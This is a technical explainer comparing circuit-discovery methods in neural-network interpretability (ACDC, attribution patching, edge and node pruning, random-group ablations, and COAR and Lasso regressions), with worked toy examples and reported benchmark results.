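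None of these guarantees makes a circuit unique. In the XOR network, a verifier could certify {2, 4} and {3, 5} equally well.

### Rival circuits in language models

A language model has too many circuits to enumerate, but a researcher can choose a few components and test every subset of those. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) did this with groups of 12 MLP neurons, testing all 4,096 subsets of each group. The test questions require two steps. For example, to answer "Scar" to "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", the first step is to identify the main character, Simba.

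For each question, Yavuz patched the chosen neurons with their values from the question's first step alone. In one example, the first step was "Who is the main character of The Lion King?", and he looked for subsets that made the model prefer "Simba" to "Scar". The smallest such subset had four neurons in Qwen3-1.7B, seven in Gemma-3-1B and eight in Llama-3.2-1B.

Patching all 12 neurons changed the preferred answer in 28 cases across the three models. In 17 of these, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer on their own. This happened in 3 of 10 cases for Qwen, 7 of 10 for Llama and 7 of 8 for Gemma. It was more common when the model had a slight preference for the right answer (13 of 15 cases) than when it had a strong one (4 of 13), although Yavuz chose the dividing line between slight and strong after seeing some of the results.

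Patching these subsets changes the answer, but they may not be able to produce the right answer by themselves, so they aren't circuits in the usual sense. The study was also small, with at most 11 questions per model. Each group contained only 12 neurons, chosen for their strong effects, so a subset that looked unique could have had alternatives elsewhere in the model that worked equally well.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, tested circuits that work with everything else set to zero. They found one for IOI in GPT-2, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and both ranked the right name above the wrong one every time. They shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges in the two circuits combined. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46, so the overlap is roughly double what chance would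 produce, although Chen and colleagues describe it as close to chance.

They also removed each circuit and tested the rest of the network, which chose the right name less than half the time. This is odd, because the network without the first circuit still contains 93% of the second. Either the 96 shared edges are important or some edges outside the second circuit interfere with what is left of it. A low overlap therefore doesn't prove that two circuits work independently inside the intact network.

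Ranking two names correctly also isn't a very demanding test. Chen and colleagues found a circuit for IOI with just three edges, and still found good circuits after excluding any one of those edges. A stricter score, such as how closely the circuit matches the full network's probabilities, might rule out some of these alternative circuits.

### What finding one circuit proves

If many circuits pass the test, a search that returns one of them shows that this circuit is sufficient to produce the behaviour, but not that it is the network's only way of producing it.

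Repeating the search in a different order may not reveal the others. In the XOR network, removing any one of components 1 to 5 from the full network breaks it, while component 6 can always be removed. A search that makes one pass, removing one component at a time, therefore returns {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} in all 720 possible orders, even though that set isn't one of the five minimal circuits.

If the faithfulness test is monotonic, we can check whether there is only one minimal faithful circuit by removing components one at a time from the full network. Every faithful circuit must contain all the components whose removal breaks the behaviour. If these components form a faithful circuit together, it is the only minimal one. Otherwise, there are at least two. For GPT-2 small's 144 heads, this takes 145 evaluations, one for each removal and one to test the resulting set.

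In the earlier three-component network, where the behaviour needs C together with A or B, only C is indispensable. C alone doesn't produce the behaviour, so there must be more than one minimal circuit. But the check can fail if the test isn't monotonic. In the XOR network, it would wrongly identify {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} as the only minimal circuit.

Méloux and colleagues suggest two ways to respond to non-uniqueness. If understanding a network requires a single explanation, the field needs stricter criteria. If an explanation only has to help us predict and control the network, several may be acceptable. The forum series gives some support to the first option. Its extra tests reduced the candidates to one set of neurons, but did not determine the wiring.

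The second option is more appealing if the rival circuits are versions of the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* argues that search methods seem to draw from a class of equivalent circuits, so a difference in structure doesn't by itself show a difference in mechanism. However, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that its alternative circuits weren't functionally interchangeable. Researchers therefore have to test in each case whether two circuits are equivalent.

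Equally faithful circuits can lead to different conclusions about how to control a network. In the three-component network, someone who knows only about {A, C} would expect disabling A to stop the behaviour, but the behaviour would continue through B. Someone who knows about both circuits would disable C.

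## How do greedy, gradient-based and learned-mask searches cut the work?

Circuit searches in language models test only a tiny fraction of the possible subsets and return one. The most common searches remove edges one at a time, rank all the edges using gradients, or train a set of on-off switches. Random-sampling methods have to compete with these searches, some of which already take very little compute.

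### Removing edges one at a time

Conmy and colleagues' ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery) starts with the full computational graph and works backwards from the output. At each node, it goes through the incoming edges and does the following for each one:

1. Replace the value on the edge with its value from a corrupted prompt, keeping all earlier removals in place.
2. Run the network on the prompts and measure its KL divergence from the intact network.
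3. If the divergence has risen by less than a threshold τ, leave the edge out permanently. Otherwise, restore it.

Unlike the logit difference, KL divergence doesn't reward a circuit for doing the task better than the full network. Some of the IOI circuits in the 2023 experiments had logit differences above 15, compared with about 4 for the full model. Conmy and colleagues measured how well ACDC recovered the edges of the published IOI circuit, on a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing gets about 0.5. ACDC scored 0.87 using KL divergence and 0.59 using the logit difference.

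The threshold τ controls the circuit's size. With τ = 0.0575, ACDC kept nine heads for IOI, all of them among the 26 in Wang and colleagues' circuit, but no negative name movers. With τ = 0.004, it kept 443 edges, and the resulting circuit included the negative name movers but also many heads that weren't in Wang and colleagues' circuit.

ACDC can produce an unfaithful circuit even with a low threshold. It compares each removal with the network just before that removal, so small losses can accumulate. A thousand removals that each add 0.001 to the divergence would all be accepted at a threshold of 0.004, but together they would add 1.

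ACDC needs at most one evaluation per edge, or about 32,000 for GPT-2 small. It can often skip some of them, because once a head has lost all its outgoing edges, the edges into it can't affect the output. The nine-head IOI search took eight minutes on one GPU, using 50 sentences and a simplified graph that didn't separate queries, keys and values. Searches that kept more than 10% of the edges sometimes took several hours.

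### The effect of removal order

In the three-component network from earlier, the behaviour needs C and at least one of A and B, so ablating only A or only B has no effect. A researcher who ablated each component separately would wrongly conclude that only C matters.

Sequential removal avoids this mistake because it tests each component with the earlier removals still in place. The search removes whichever of A and B it tests first, and then has to keep the other. It always keeps C. Three of the six orders therefore give {B, C} and the other three give {A, C}. Both are minimal circuits, but each has a false negative, since the network also uses the component that the search removed.

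Conmy and colleagues found the same thing in a one-layer transformer they built with two heads feeding an OR gate. ACDC removed the head it tested first and kept the other.

ACDC normally tests edges from later layers before those from earlier ones. If two heads in different layers can replace each other and both feed the same component, it therefore tends to keep the one in the earlier layer. Repeating the search in the same order would miss the other head again.

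There is less evidence about how much the order matters in trained models. In one experiment on a two-layer model that continues repeated patterns, Conmy and colleagues noticed that ACDC found better circuits when it tested the heads within each layer in increasing numerical order.

The order mattered more in a version that aimed to match the full network's logit difference instead of minimising KL divergence. A component that raises the logit difference looks harmful when the current circuit is above the target and useful when it is below. During a single search, the logit difference varied between 1.5 and 5.0. These isolated observations don't show how much a circuit typically changes with the order.

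### Estimating every edge at once

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) introduced edge attribution patching (EAP), which needs much less computation. It uses a gradient to estimate the effect of patching each edge separately.

Let L be the score, and let e be the value on one edge. This value is e_clean on the original prompt and e_corr on the corrupted one. If L were a straight-line function of e, its slope at e_clean would tell us exactly how much patching the edge would change it. In general L is curved, so the slope gives only an approximation:

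L(e_corr) ≈ L(e_clean) + (e_corr − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e

This is a first-order Taylor expansion, with the slope ∂L/∂e measured at e_clean. The last term is the edge's attribution score. An edge carries a list of numbers, so the dot means multiplying each number's change by its slope and adding the results.

The method takes little compute because a single backward pass gives all the slopes. A backward pass is the calculation used in training to find how the score depends on every value inside the network. Each node's input is the sum of its incoming edges, so all the edges entering the same input have the same slope. EAP therefore needs only three passes, however many edges the model has: one forward pass on the corrupted prompt, and one forward and one backward pass on the original. Patching every edge of GPT-2 small separately would take about 32,000 forward passes per prompt.

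The researcher then ranks the edges by the absolute value of their scores and keeps as many from the top as she wants. One ranking gives circuits of every size, whereas ACDC needs a new search for each threshold.

Syed and colleagues found that the attribution scores can be poor estimates of the true patching effects, explaining only 27% of their variation on a small model that completes Python documentation. EAP still recovered the published circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks. A ranking can be useful even if its scores are inaccurate, as long as the important edges come near the top. On the documentation task, running ACDC on the edges EAP kept gave better results than EAP alone. The published circuits may omit some edges and include unnecessary ones, so agreement with them is only a rough guide to accuracy.

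### Averaging the gradient

EAP can miss an important edge if the slope of the score is zero at the edge's original value. Suppose the edge has value e, and the score equals e up to a maximum of 1. If e is 2 on the original prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, patching the edge lowers the score from 1 to 0. But the slope at e = 2 is zero, so EAP estimates that patching the edge has no effect.

KL divergence is at its minimum of zero when the network is intact, so its slope there is zero for every edge and EAP can't use it.

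Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, address this with EAP-IG, where IG stands for integrated gradients. Instead of measuring the slope only at the original prompt, EAP-IG averages it over several blends of the two prompts. Words can't be blended, but the lists of numbers that represent them (their embeddings) can. For an edge from node u to node v, the score is:

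(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σ ∂L/∂v, measured at x′ + (k/m)(x − x′) for k = 1, 2, …, m

Here x and x′ are the embeddings of the original and corrupted prompts, zᵤ and z′ᵤ are node u's outputs on them, and ∂L/∂v is the slope of L with respect to v's input.

In the example above, suppose that blending the prompts moves e in equal steps. With m = 5, the slopes at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2 are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which average 0.4. Multiplying 0.4 by the change in e, −2, gives an estimate of −0.8. The true effect is −1, so this estimate is much better than zero.

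Hanna and colleagues found that five steps were enough in practice. The last blend is the original prompt, so the method needs six forward and five backward passes per pair of prompts. The number of passes doesn't grow with the number of edges either.

In a comparison on six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit performs as well as the full network. The gap was largest on subject-verb agreement, where the model has to continue "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb. EAP's circuits failed completely until they had 1,000 edges, partly because they left out the essential edge from the input to the first MLP layer.

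On IOI, however, when the score was the logit difference, both methods' circuits levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits based on real patching quickly passed 0.8.

EAP-IG's advantage over EAP is that its few dozen top-ranked edges more closely matched those found by real patching, although its total error was about as large. Its scores can also change with the sample of prompts. AtP*, a variant of attribution patching, corrects some of the errors in a different way.

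### Why single-edge scores miss interactions

Each edge's score estimates the effect of removing that edge while the others stay in place. The effect of removing two edges is the sum of their separate effects plus an interaction, which single-edge scores leave out. A researcher who builds a circuit from the highest-scoring edges therefore assumes that removing many low-scoring edges together does little harm. Even exact patching has this problem if it tests each edge separately. Measuring the interaction between every pair of edges in GPT-2 small would take about 528 million evaluations, and larger groups can interact too.

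In the three-component network, let a, b and c be the strengths of components A, B and C, from 0 (ablated) to 1 (intact). The formula c(a + b − ab) gives the right score for all eight subsets and varies smoothly between them, so we can calculate its slopes. The slope for A is c(1 − b), which is zero when B is intact, even though A affects the score when B is ablated and C is intact.

| Method | A | B | C |
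|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate each component alone | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Slope at the full network | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Slope averaged from 0 to full strength | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

The averaged slope detects A and B because it includes points where both are weak, and there each of them makes a difference. (This version strengthens the components themselves, whereas EAP-IG blends the inputs, so EAP-IG has no guarantee of giving these values.)

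Even from the averaged scores, we can't tell which components work together, or that the circuit needs only one of A and B. The scores of A and B add up to 1/3, but the two achieve nothing without C. A and C together produce the whole behaviour, yet their scores add up to only 5/6.

Conmy and colleagues tried a gradient-based ranking on their transformer with the OR gate. It found neither of the two heads, while ACDC found one.

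### Learning which edges to keep

Instead of scoring edges separately, a researcher can train all the choices together. She leaves the model's weights unchanged and gives each edge a mask, a number z between 0 and 1. The edge then carries a mixture of its real and corrupted values:

z × real value + (1 − z) × corrupted value

A mask of 1 keeps an edge and a mask of 0 removes it. Training adjusts the masks by gradient descent to bring the circuit's output closer to the full network's while removing as many edges as possible. Each mask's gradient depends on the current values of all the others, so the search can account for some interactions between edges.

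Subnetwork probing works this way, but with masks on nodes rather than edges. It was originally used to find parts of a network that contain linguistic information. Conmy and colleagues adapted it to circuits by training it on KL divergence and mixing in corrupted values instead of zeros.

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, put masks on the edges, which takes much more memory. A transformer normally needs to keep only the sum of its components' outputs in the residual stream, but Edge Pruning has to store each output separately because each later component may receive a different mixture of them.

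#### The hard concrete distribution

The final circuit has to include or exclude each edge, but gradient descent can't adjust a yes-or-no choice because it has no slope. Gradient descent can train mask values that are fractions, but the network may come to depend on an edge that is 40% present, and rounding that edge's mask value to 0 or 1 could then break the circuit.

Edge Pruning avoids both problems by drawing each mask at random from a hard concrete distribution, which often produces exactly 0 or 1 but still has a usable slope. Each edge has a trainable number, log α, that controls how likely it is to survive. The usual version works as follows:

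1. Draw a random number u between 0 and 1.
2. Calculate s = σ((log(u/(1 − u)) + log α)/β), where σ is the sigmoid function, which converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The constant β is about 2/3.
3. Stretch the result to run from −0.1 to 1.1, by calculating 1.2s − 0.1.
4. Replace anything below 0 with 0, and anything above 1 with 1.

The last two steps are what make exact zeros and ones common:

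| log α | Chance of exactly 0 | Chance of a value in between | Chance of exactly 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 80% | 18% | 1% |
| 0 | 17% | 66% | 17% |
| 3 | 1% | 18% | 80% |

All the randomness comes from u, which doesn't depend on log α, so the training program can calculate how a small change in log α would have changed the mask and adjust log α accordingly. As log α moves away from zero, the mask becomes more predictable. At the end of training, a cutoff turns each mask into a yes or no.

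#### The sparsity penalty

Without a penalty, training would have little reason to remove anything. We can't use the number of remaining edges as the penalty, because it changes in jumps and has no slope. But the chance that a mask is above zero changes smoothly with log α:

P(z > 0) = σ(log α + β log 11)

The 11 is the ratio 1.1/0.1 from the stretched range. Adding up these chances gives the expected number of edges. The simplest penalty multiplies this total by a constant λ, so each additional expected edge adds λ to the penalty.

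Edge Pruning instead sets a target t for the fraction of edges removed. If s is the current fraction, the penalty is λ₁(t − s) + λ₂(t − s)². The target rises gradually during training, and the program also adjusts λ₁ and λ₂ so that the penalty keeps pushing s towards t. Bhaskar and colleagues added a second set of masks for whole nodes because it was hard to reach very small circuits with edge masks alone.

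Learned masks can still miss redundant components. Suppose we train a simplified mask on the three-component network, where a, b and c are now the chances of keeping each component. The expected score is c(a + b − ab), and we subtract a small penalty λ for each component kept. The slope with respect to a is c(1 − b) − λ.

If the network almost always keeps B, this slope is negative and training removes A. If it rarely keeps B, the slope is positive and training keeps A. Training therefore ends with either {A, C} or {B, C}, and if A and B start out equal, random noise determines which. In Conmy and colleagues' OR-gate test, subnetwork probing likewise found only one of the two heads, along with several unnecessary nodes.

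Training can also find a circuit that the network doesn't use. Conmy and colleagues shuffled some of a model's weights so that it could no longer do its task, then searched it for circuits that imitated the original model. Subnetwork probing had some success at this, especially when it replaced removed components with zeros. A method that can produce the behaviour from a scrambled network might also create part of the circuit it finds in a normal one.

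### Accuracy and running time

In 2024, Bhaskar and colleagues compared Edge Pruning with ACDC and EAP on IOI sentences from 30 templates. They ran every search on a single H100 GPU, and each method removed about 96.6% of GPT-2 small's edges. A lower KL divergence means a more faithful circuit.

| Method | KL, 200 examples | Time | KL, 400 examples | Time | KL, 100,000 examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
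| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | 0.88 | 11.3 hours | not run | not run |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.66 | 43 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.22 | 49 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

A circuit that gave the two names equal probability would have a KL divergence of about 0.69, so the ACDC and EAP circuits were very poor at this size. Extra examples barely affected Edge Pruning's running time because the number of training steps was fixed. It used each example many times when there were 200, and most only once when there were 100,000.

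Syed and colleagues found that EAP beat ACDC on overlap with published circuits, whereas Bhaskar and colleagues found EAP's high KL divergence when measuring faithfulness. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because Hanna and colleagues showed that overlap and faithfulness can differ considerably. For example, the circuit for naming a capital's country shared many of its nodes with the circuit for naming an object's category. The category circuit achieved a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit achieved only 0.2 on the category task. Overlap was the same in both directions, so it couldn't have predicted this difference.

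The comparison also slightly favours Edge Pruning, because that method trains on KL divergence, the measure the table uses. EAP can't use KL divergence, and the table doesn't include EAP-IG, which can.

Learned masks can also handle much larger models. Bhaskar and colleagues applied Edge Pruning to CodeLlama-13B, which has about 3.9 million edges, using 32 H100 GPUs. The task was to evaluate logical expressions such as "(not False) and True". A circuit of 1,041 edges got 79% right, compared with 82% for the full model. ACDC would need up to 3.9 million evaluations to search the same graph.

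### Masks for neurons, heads and layers

Even a small set of edges may connect large components that are mostly irrelevant. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) trains masks for whole attention and MLP layers, individual heads and individual neurons at the same time. If the mask for a layer is off, everything inside it is off too. The method uses about 55,000 masks for GPT-2 small. Training draws the masks from the hard concrete distribution and penalises the expected number of nodes kept.

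For IOI, this removed 76% of the heads, half of the MLP layers and most of the MLP neurons, and the circuit still ranked the right name above the wrong one 96% of the time. Edge Pruning's circuit was right 95% of the time but kept parts of every MLP layer.

However, the smaller circuit was less faithful than Edge Pruning's, with a KL divergence of 0.47 compared with 0.17, though its logit difference was higher (5.0 compared with 3.6). Haider and colleagues' training objective also rewards a clear preference for the right answer, which may explain why the circuit did well on the task but imitated the model less closely.

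| Method | Time | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-granular node pruning | 6 minutes | 6 GB |
| EAP | 21 seconds | 73 GB |
| Edge Pruning | 46 minutes | 33 GB |

The times for EAP and Edge Pruning are identical to those Bhaskar and colleagues reported for 200 examples, so they may come from that paper rather than from new measurements. Haider and colleagues also loaded all the examples at once for EAP, which used more memory than smaller batches would have.

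Node pruning still has the advantage of low memory use, and could search Llama-3.1-8B on a single 40 GB GPU. For IOI, it removed 91% of that model's heads. On Llama-3.2-1B, five searches with different random starting points kept very similar sets of heads. But the method doesn't identify the connections between nodes, so a researcher would need another search to work out how information moves through the circuit.

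### Results on a shared benchmark

These comparisons used different tasks, prompts and measures of success, so it is hard to say which method is best. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) provides a common benchmark with four tasks: IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. It includes GPT-2 small and three newer models with up to 8 billion parameters, plus a model trained to contain a known circuit. Every method must use the same corrupted prompts, and the final test set is private.

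MIB doesn't judge a method by a single circuit. It asks for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and measures the faithfulness of each:

faithfulness = (circuit's score − score with everything ablated) / (full network's score − score with everything ablated)

CPR is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, and is higher for circuits that do the task well. CMD is the area between that curve and a faithfulness of 1, and is lower for circuits that behave like the full network. Including a component that hurts performance can worsen CPR but improve CMD, so the two measures separate goals that earlier papers often mixed.

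Averaging over circuit sizes prevents a lucky choice of threshold from deciding the result. But the formulas give equal weight to equal ranges of size, so circuits with more than half of the edges get half of the weight, while those with less than 2%, which are the easiest to interpret, get only 2%. A method could therefore score well on MIB without being the best at finding small circuits.

Mueller and colleagues found that gradient-based attribution and learned masks performed best. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a later competition on the same benchmark and reports particularly good results from combining several methods and from filtering out components whose effects were unstable. The success of both techniques suggests that the errors in a single ranking are partly random.

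Removing components one at a time is still useful when each test takes a lot of computation but is very reliable, as in the certified search that Hadad and colleagues published in 2026. Even then, the order of removal can affect which circuit the search returns.

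## What can be learned by removing random groups of components?

When we ablate one component at a time, each evaluation tells us about only that component. When we ablate a random group, each evaluation tells us something about every component, since each one is either in the group or outside it. The simplest method is to toss a coin for each component to decide whether to ablate it, score the resulting network, and repeat this many times. A component's estimated effect is the average score of the runs that kept it minus the average score of the runs that ablated it.

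In the three-component network, where the behaviour needs C together with A or B, all eight subsets are equally likely if a fair coin decides whether to keep each component. Two of the four subsets with A produce the behaviour, an average of 0.5. Of the four without A, only {B, C} does, an average of 0.25. The estimate for A is the difference, 0.25, and B gets the same. C gets 0.75, because three of the four subsets with C produce the behaviour and none without it do. The method therefore detects A and B, which removing one component at a time would miss.

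### Noise from the other components

In a larger network we can only sample the subsets, so the estimates are noisy. Suppose that 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads each add one point to the score, the others add nothing, and the effects add up. Each run removes about half of the other useful heads, and the score varies with how many are removed. After m evaluations, the estimate for a useful head has a typical error of √(25/m) points, which is 0.42 points for 144 evaluations. Random groups are a poor choice here, because ablating each head separately would take the same number of evaluations and measure every effect exactly on those prompts.

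But the formula for the error doesn't include the total number of components, so with 2,500 evaluations the typical error is 0.1 points whether the network has 144 components or a million. Removing each component separately would take a million evaluations in the larger network. Removing random groups is therefore most useful when a network has a great many components and few of them matter.

### The ablation rate decides what we measure

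If we keep each component with probability q instead of 1/2, the estimate for A is q(1 − q), because A makes a difference only when C is present and B is absent. The estimate for C is 1 − (1 − q)², the chance that at least one of A and B is present.

| Chance of keeping each component | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.99 |
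| 99% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

When 90% of components are kept, B is nearly always there to replace A, so A seems to contribute almost nothing. When only 10% are kept, even C scores low, because the components it works with are usually missing. None of these estimates is wrong. A low ablation rate measures what a component contributes to a nearly intact network, and a high rate measures what it contributes when most of the network is gone. Shapley values avoid the need to choose a rate by averaging over groups of every size.

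### Random groups compared with gradients

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, tested whether random groups could be used to find important components with less compute than gradients require. They ran the tests on four Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. The components were individual MLP neurons in one set of experiments and the queries, keys, values and outputs of attention heads in another. The researchers counted each component separately at every token position. Pythia-12B has 737,280 MLP neurons, so even a seven-token prompt gives about 5.2 million components.

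They defined a component's true effect as the size of the change in the score when they patched that component alone. The score was the negative log probability of the right next token. They compared gradients with three methods that patch groups:

- Subsampling is the coin-tossing method above, with patching as the form of ablation.
- Blocks divides the components at random into fixed groups and patches each group once. It then tests the members individually, starting with the group that had the largest effect.
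- Hierarchical divides each group into smaller groups, and keeps following the ones with large effects.

Suppose only one of 10,000 components matters. With blocks of 100, we need 100 evaluations to find the right block and up to 100 more to find the component. Splitting the groups in three at each level takes about 27 evaluations. But both methods can fail if a group contains two components with opposite effects, since patching them together may change very little. Subsampling draws new groups each time, so the same two components aren't always patched together.

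If components interact only in pairs, subsampling's estimate for a component differs from the effect of patching that component alone by p times the sum of its interactions, where p is the chance of patching each component. In the three-component network, ablating A alone does nothing, but at p = 0.1 the estimate for A is 0.09, nearly all of it from A's interaction with B. Kramár and colleagues treat the contribution from interactions as a bias because they want to know the separate effects, but it would be the most useful part of the estimate for a researcher looking for backup components.

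They tried p = 0.01 and p = 0.03 because larger values had done consistently worse early on. Even at p = 0.01, each run on the seven-token prompt patches about 52,000 neurons.

### Two ways for gradients to fail

The gradient method in this comparison was attribution patching (AtP), which works like EAP but scores nodes instead of edges. Kramár and colleagues found two common reasons why AtP misses important components.

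Gradient estimates of the effect of patching can fail when attention is saturated. An attention head converts its raw scores into weights between 0 and 1 along an S-shaped curve that is almost flat near either end. Suppose patching a key moves the input of this curve from 6 to −2. The attention weight falls from 0.998 to 0.12, a change of −0.88. The slope at 6 is only about 0.0025, so the gradient predicts a change of −0.02. One fix is to calculate the new attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the network. This takes less compute than two extra forward passes for all the queries and keys together.

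Cancellation can also make estimates of a component's effect inaccurate. A component can affect the output directly and through later layers, and these effects can nearly cancel. If the direct effect is +10 and the indirect effect is −9, the total is +1. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 10% would give an estimate of 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true total.

Kramár and colleagues fix this with GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and then averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. If blocking a layer removes part of the indirect effect, the direct and indirect effects no longer cancel in that estimate, and the average rises. Pythia-12B needs 36 backward passes, although reusing intermediate results can roughly halve the computation. AtP with both fixes is called AtP*.

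### The cost of finding the most important components

A fair comparison of the methods has to include the forward passes used to check their results. Kramár and colleagues used each method to rank all the components, then patched the components individually in that order until they had found the true top K. They counted the forward passes for both the ranking and the checks. A perfect ranking would need K checks. An unimportant component ranked near the top adds only one check, but an important component ranked near the bottom can add thousands or even millions.

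AtP did substantially better than subsampling, blocks and hierarchical search, which all did better than patching every component in turn. AtP* improved on AtP by finding important components that plain gradients had ranked far too low. These were a small minority, and AtP* improved less on AtP when the search only had to find 90% of the top components.

The advantage of gradients held for a prompt about the country of Barcelona, for an IOI sentence, and, to a slightly lesser extent, for two unrelated pieces of ordinary text, so it didn't depend on a neat task. It also held for effects averaged over 120 pairs of IOI sentences, or over 100 pairs that tested the choice between "a" and "an". GradDrop helped less with these averages, because cancellation tends to be specific to a prompt. The paper recommends AtP* for a single pair of prompts and, for a larger sample, either correcting only the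 attention estimates or using plain AtP if the components are neurons.

Gradients had two advantages in this comparison. Each neuron or head is a small part of the model, so patching it changes the score almost linearly. The study also defined importance as the effect of changing one component in an intact network, which is what a gradient estimates. Neither A nor B would be among the true top components by this definition.

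Removing random groups may still be better for whole layers, where a linear estimate is less reliable. If there are only a few dozen components and the prompts are short, patching each component separately takes so little computation that neither method is needed.

### Limiting what a search could have missed

Kramár and colleagues also used random groups to check whether a gradient search had missed important components. They set aside the 1,024 components that AtP* ranked highest and patched random groups of the rest. If an important component is among the rest, runs that patch it should differ on average from runs that don't.

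For each remaining component, they calculate the difference between the two averages and its standard error, which is the typical size of the sampling error. They then test the hypothesis that the true effect is at least some value θ, using Welch's t-test, a standard way of comparing two averages with unequal variances:

t = (θ − |difference|) / standard error

A large t is evidence that the effect is smaller than θ. The smallest θ that researchers can reject for every remaining component is an upper limit on the effect of any component the search missed. For example, suppose the component hardest to rule out has a difference of 0.02 and a standard error of 0.01. With a large sample, the limit at 99% confidence is about 0.02 + 2.33 × 0.01 = 0.043.

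Testing millions of components doesn't weaken the guarantee. If a component has an effect of at least θ, the search can wrongly report that no component has an effect this large only if the test wrongly rejects that component, which has at most a 1% chance of happening.

In one of the paper's examples, the limit fell fairly quickly to the size of the largest missed effect. In another, no large effect had been missed, and the limit kept falling with more samples. The check is especially efficient for a large set of prompts, because each random group can use a different prompt.

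The guarantee depends on the effects roughly adding up and on the averages having a bell-shaped distribution, which Kramár and colleagues report was usually the case when they checked. It also covers only the effect each component has separately. A backup head that does nothing until another head fails would pass the test with an effect near zero, and the researcher would miss it.

### Fitting a regression to random ablations

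Comparing averages treats the effects of all the other components as noise. A linear regression estimates all the effects together, so it can account for much of this variation. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Mądry, 2024) uses such a regression in a method called COAR (component attribution via regression). COAR gives each component a weight and predicts the score by adding the weights of the remaining components to a constant.

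The method was tested mainly on image classifiers. Each run set a random 5% or 10% of the components to zero. The score was the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any other class, so it was positive when the model was correct.

| Model | Components | Ablated per run | Number of ablations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10 | 2,306 filters | 10% | 50,000 |
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 22,720 filters | 5% | 100,000 |
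| Vision Transformer, trained on ImageNet | 82,944 weight-matrix rows | 5% | 200,000 |

If the effects of removing components simply added up, about as many ablations as there are components would determine every weight in the linear model. COAR used 2 to 22 times as many, partly because interactions between components can only appear as noise in a linear model.

We can test this design on new ablations. When Shah and colleagues removed new random sets of 5% of ResNet-50's filters, COAR's predictions had an average correlation of 0.65 with the true scores, compared with 0.34 for predictions based on removing one filter at a time. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in the scores that each method could explain, about 42% and 12%, so COAR still leaves over half unexplained.

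The comparison also favours COAR because COAR learned from ablations of the same size as those in the test, whereas single removals measure a nearly intact network. COAR also used over four times as many evaluations, though Shah and colleagues report that it still beat the alternatives when its evaluations were cut by a factor of two to five. Its predictions remained reasonably accurate at other ablation rates. On ResNet-18, the correlation fell from 0.74 at the original 10% to 0.70 at 12.5% and 0.68 at 15%.

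They then used the weights to edit models without retraining. They chose the components whose weights differed most between the examples on which they wanted to change the model's behaviour and some reference examples, and set those components to zero.

| Aim | Components removed | Accuracy on the targeted examples |
|---|---|---|
| Correct one misclassified image | 3 | wrong → right |
| Forget the class "chain-link fence" | 8 | 66% → 20% |
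| Help the worst-served group, bird photos | 210 | 64% → 83% |
| Help the worst-served group, celebrity photos | 26 | 47% → 85% |
| Disable a planted trigger | 25 | 37% → 84% |
| Resist misleading text in photos | a small subset | 54% → 86% |

Most of these edits did little damage elsewhere, although overall accuracy on the celebrity photos fell by 5%. The edits are stronger evidence than the correlations, because they show that the weights can be used to find a small set whose joint removal has the intended effect. They don't show that the set is a circuit, because removing eight filters can stop a model from recognising fences even if hundreds of others also help.

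Shah and colleagues also got predictive weights for the language models GPT-2 and Phi-2. More recent work has applied the same idea to newer language models, using far fewer ablations.

### Using far fewer ablations

If only a handful of components matter, we don't need to estimate every weight accurately. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (Bair, Xu and colleagues, 2026) takes advantage of this by using Lasso, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights and sets most of them to exactly zero. Compressed sensing is the theory of when this works. The number of measurements needed to find k important components among N grows roughly as k log(N/k) instead of N.

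One study set random groups of attention heads to zero in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, and measured the model's accuracy on 100 maths word problems from the GSM8K benchmark. It then removed the five heads estimated to harm accuracy most and tested the model on the full benchmark.

| Method of choosing five heads | Evaluations | Change in GSM8K accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy: find the most harmful removal, repeat five times | 5,120 | −55.4 |
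| Remove each head once, take the top five | 1,024 | −47.9 |
| Lasso, independent random groups | 200 | −39.5 |
| Lasso, balanced random groups | 100 | −48.4 |

The balanced version removes every head about equally often, so it doesn't waste evaluations on some heads while learning little about others. The −48.4 seems to come from a fairly good run, since Bair and colleagues report an average of −40.6 over three runs with 100 evaluations. Even that average is most of the damage, with a tenth of the evaluations needed to remove each head once. Accuracy on four general benchmarks fell by only about one point.

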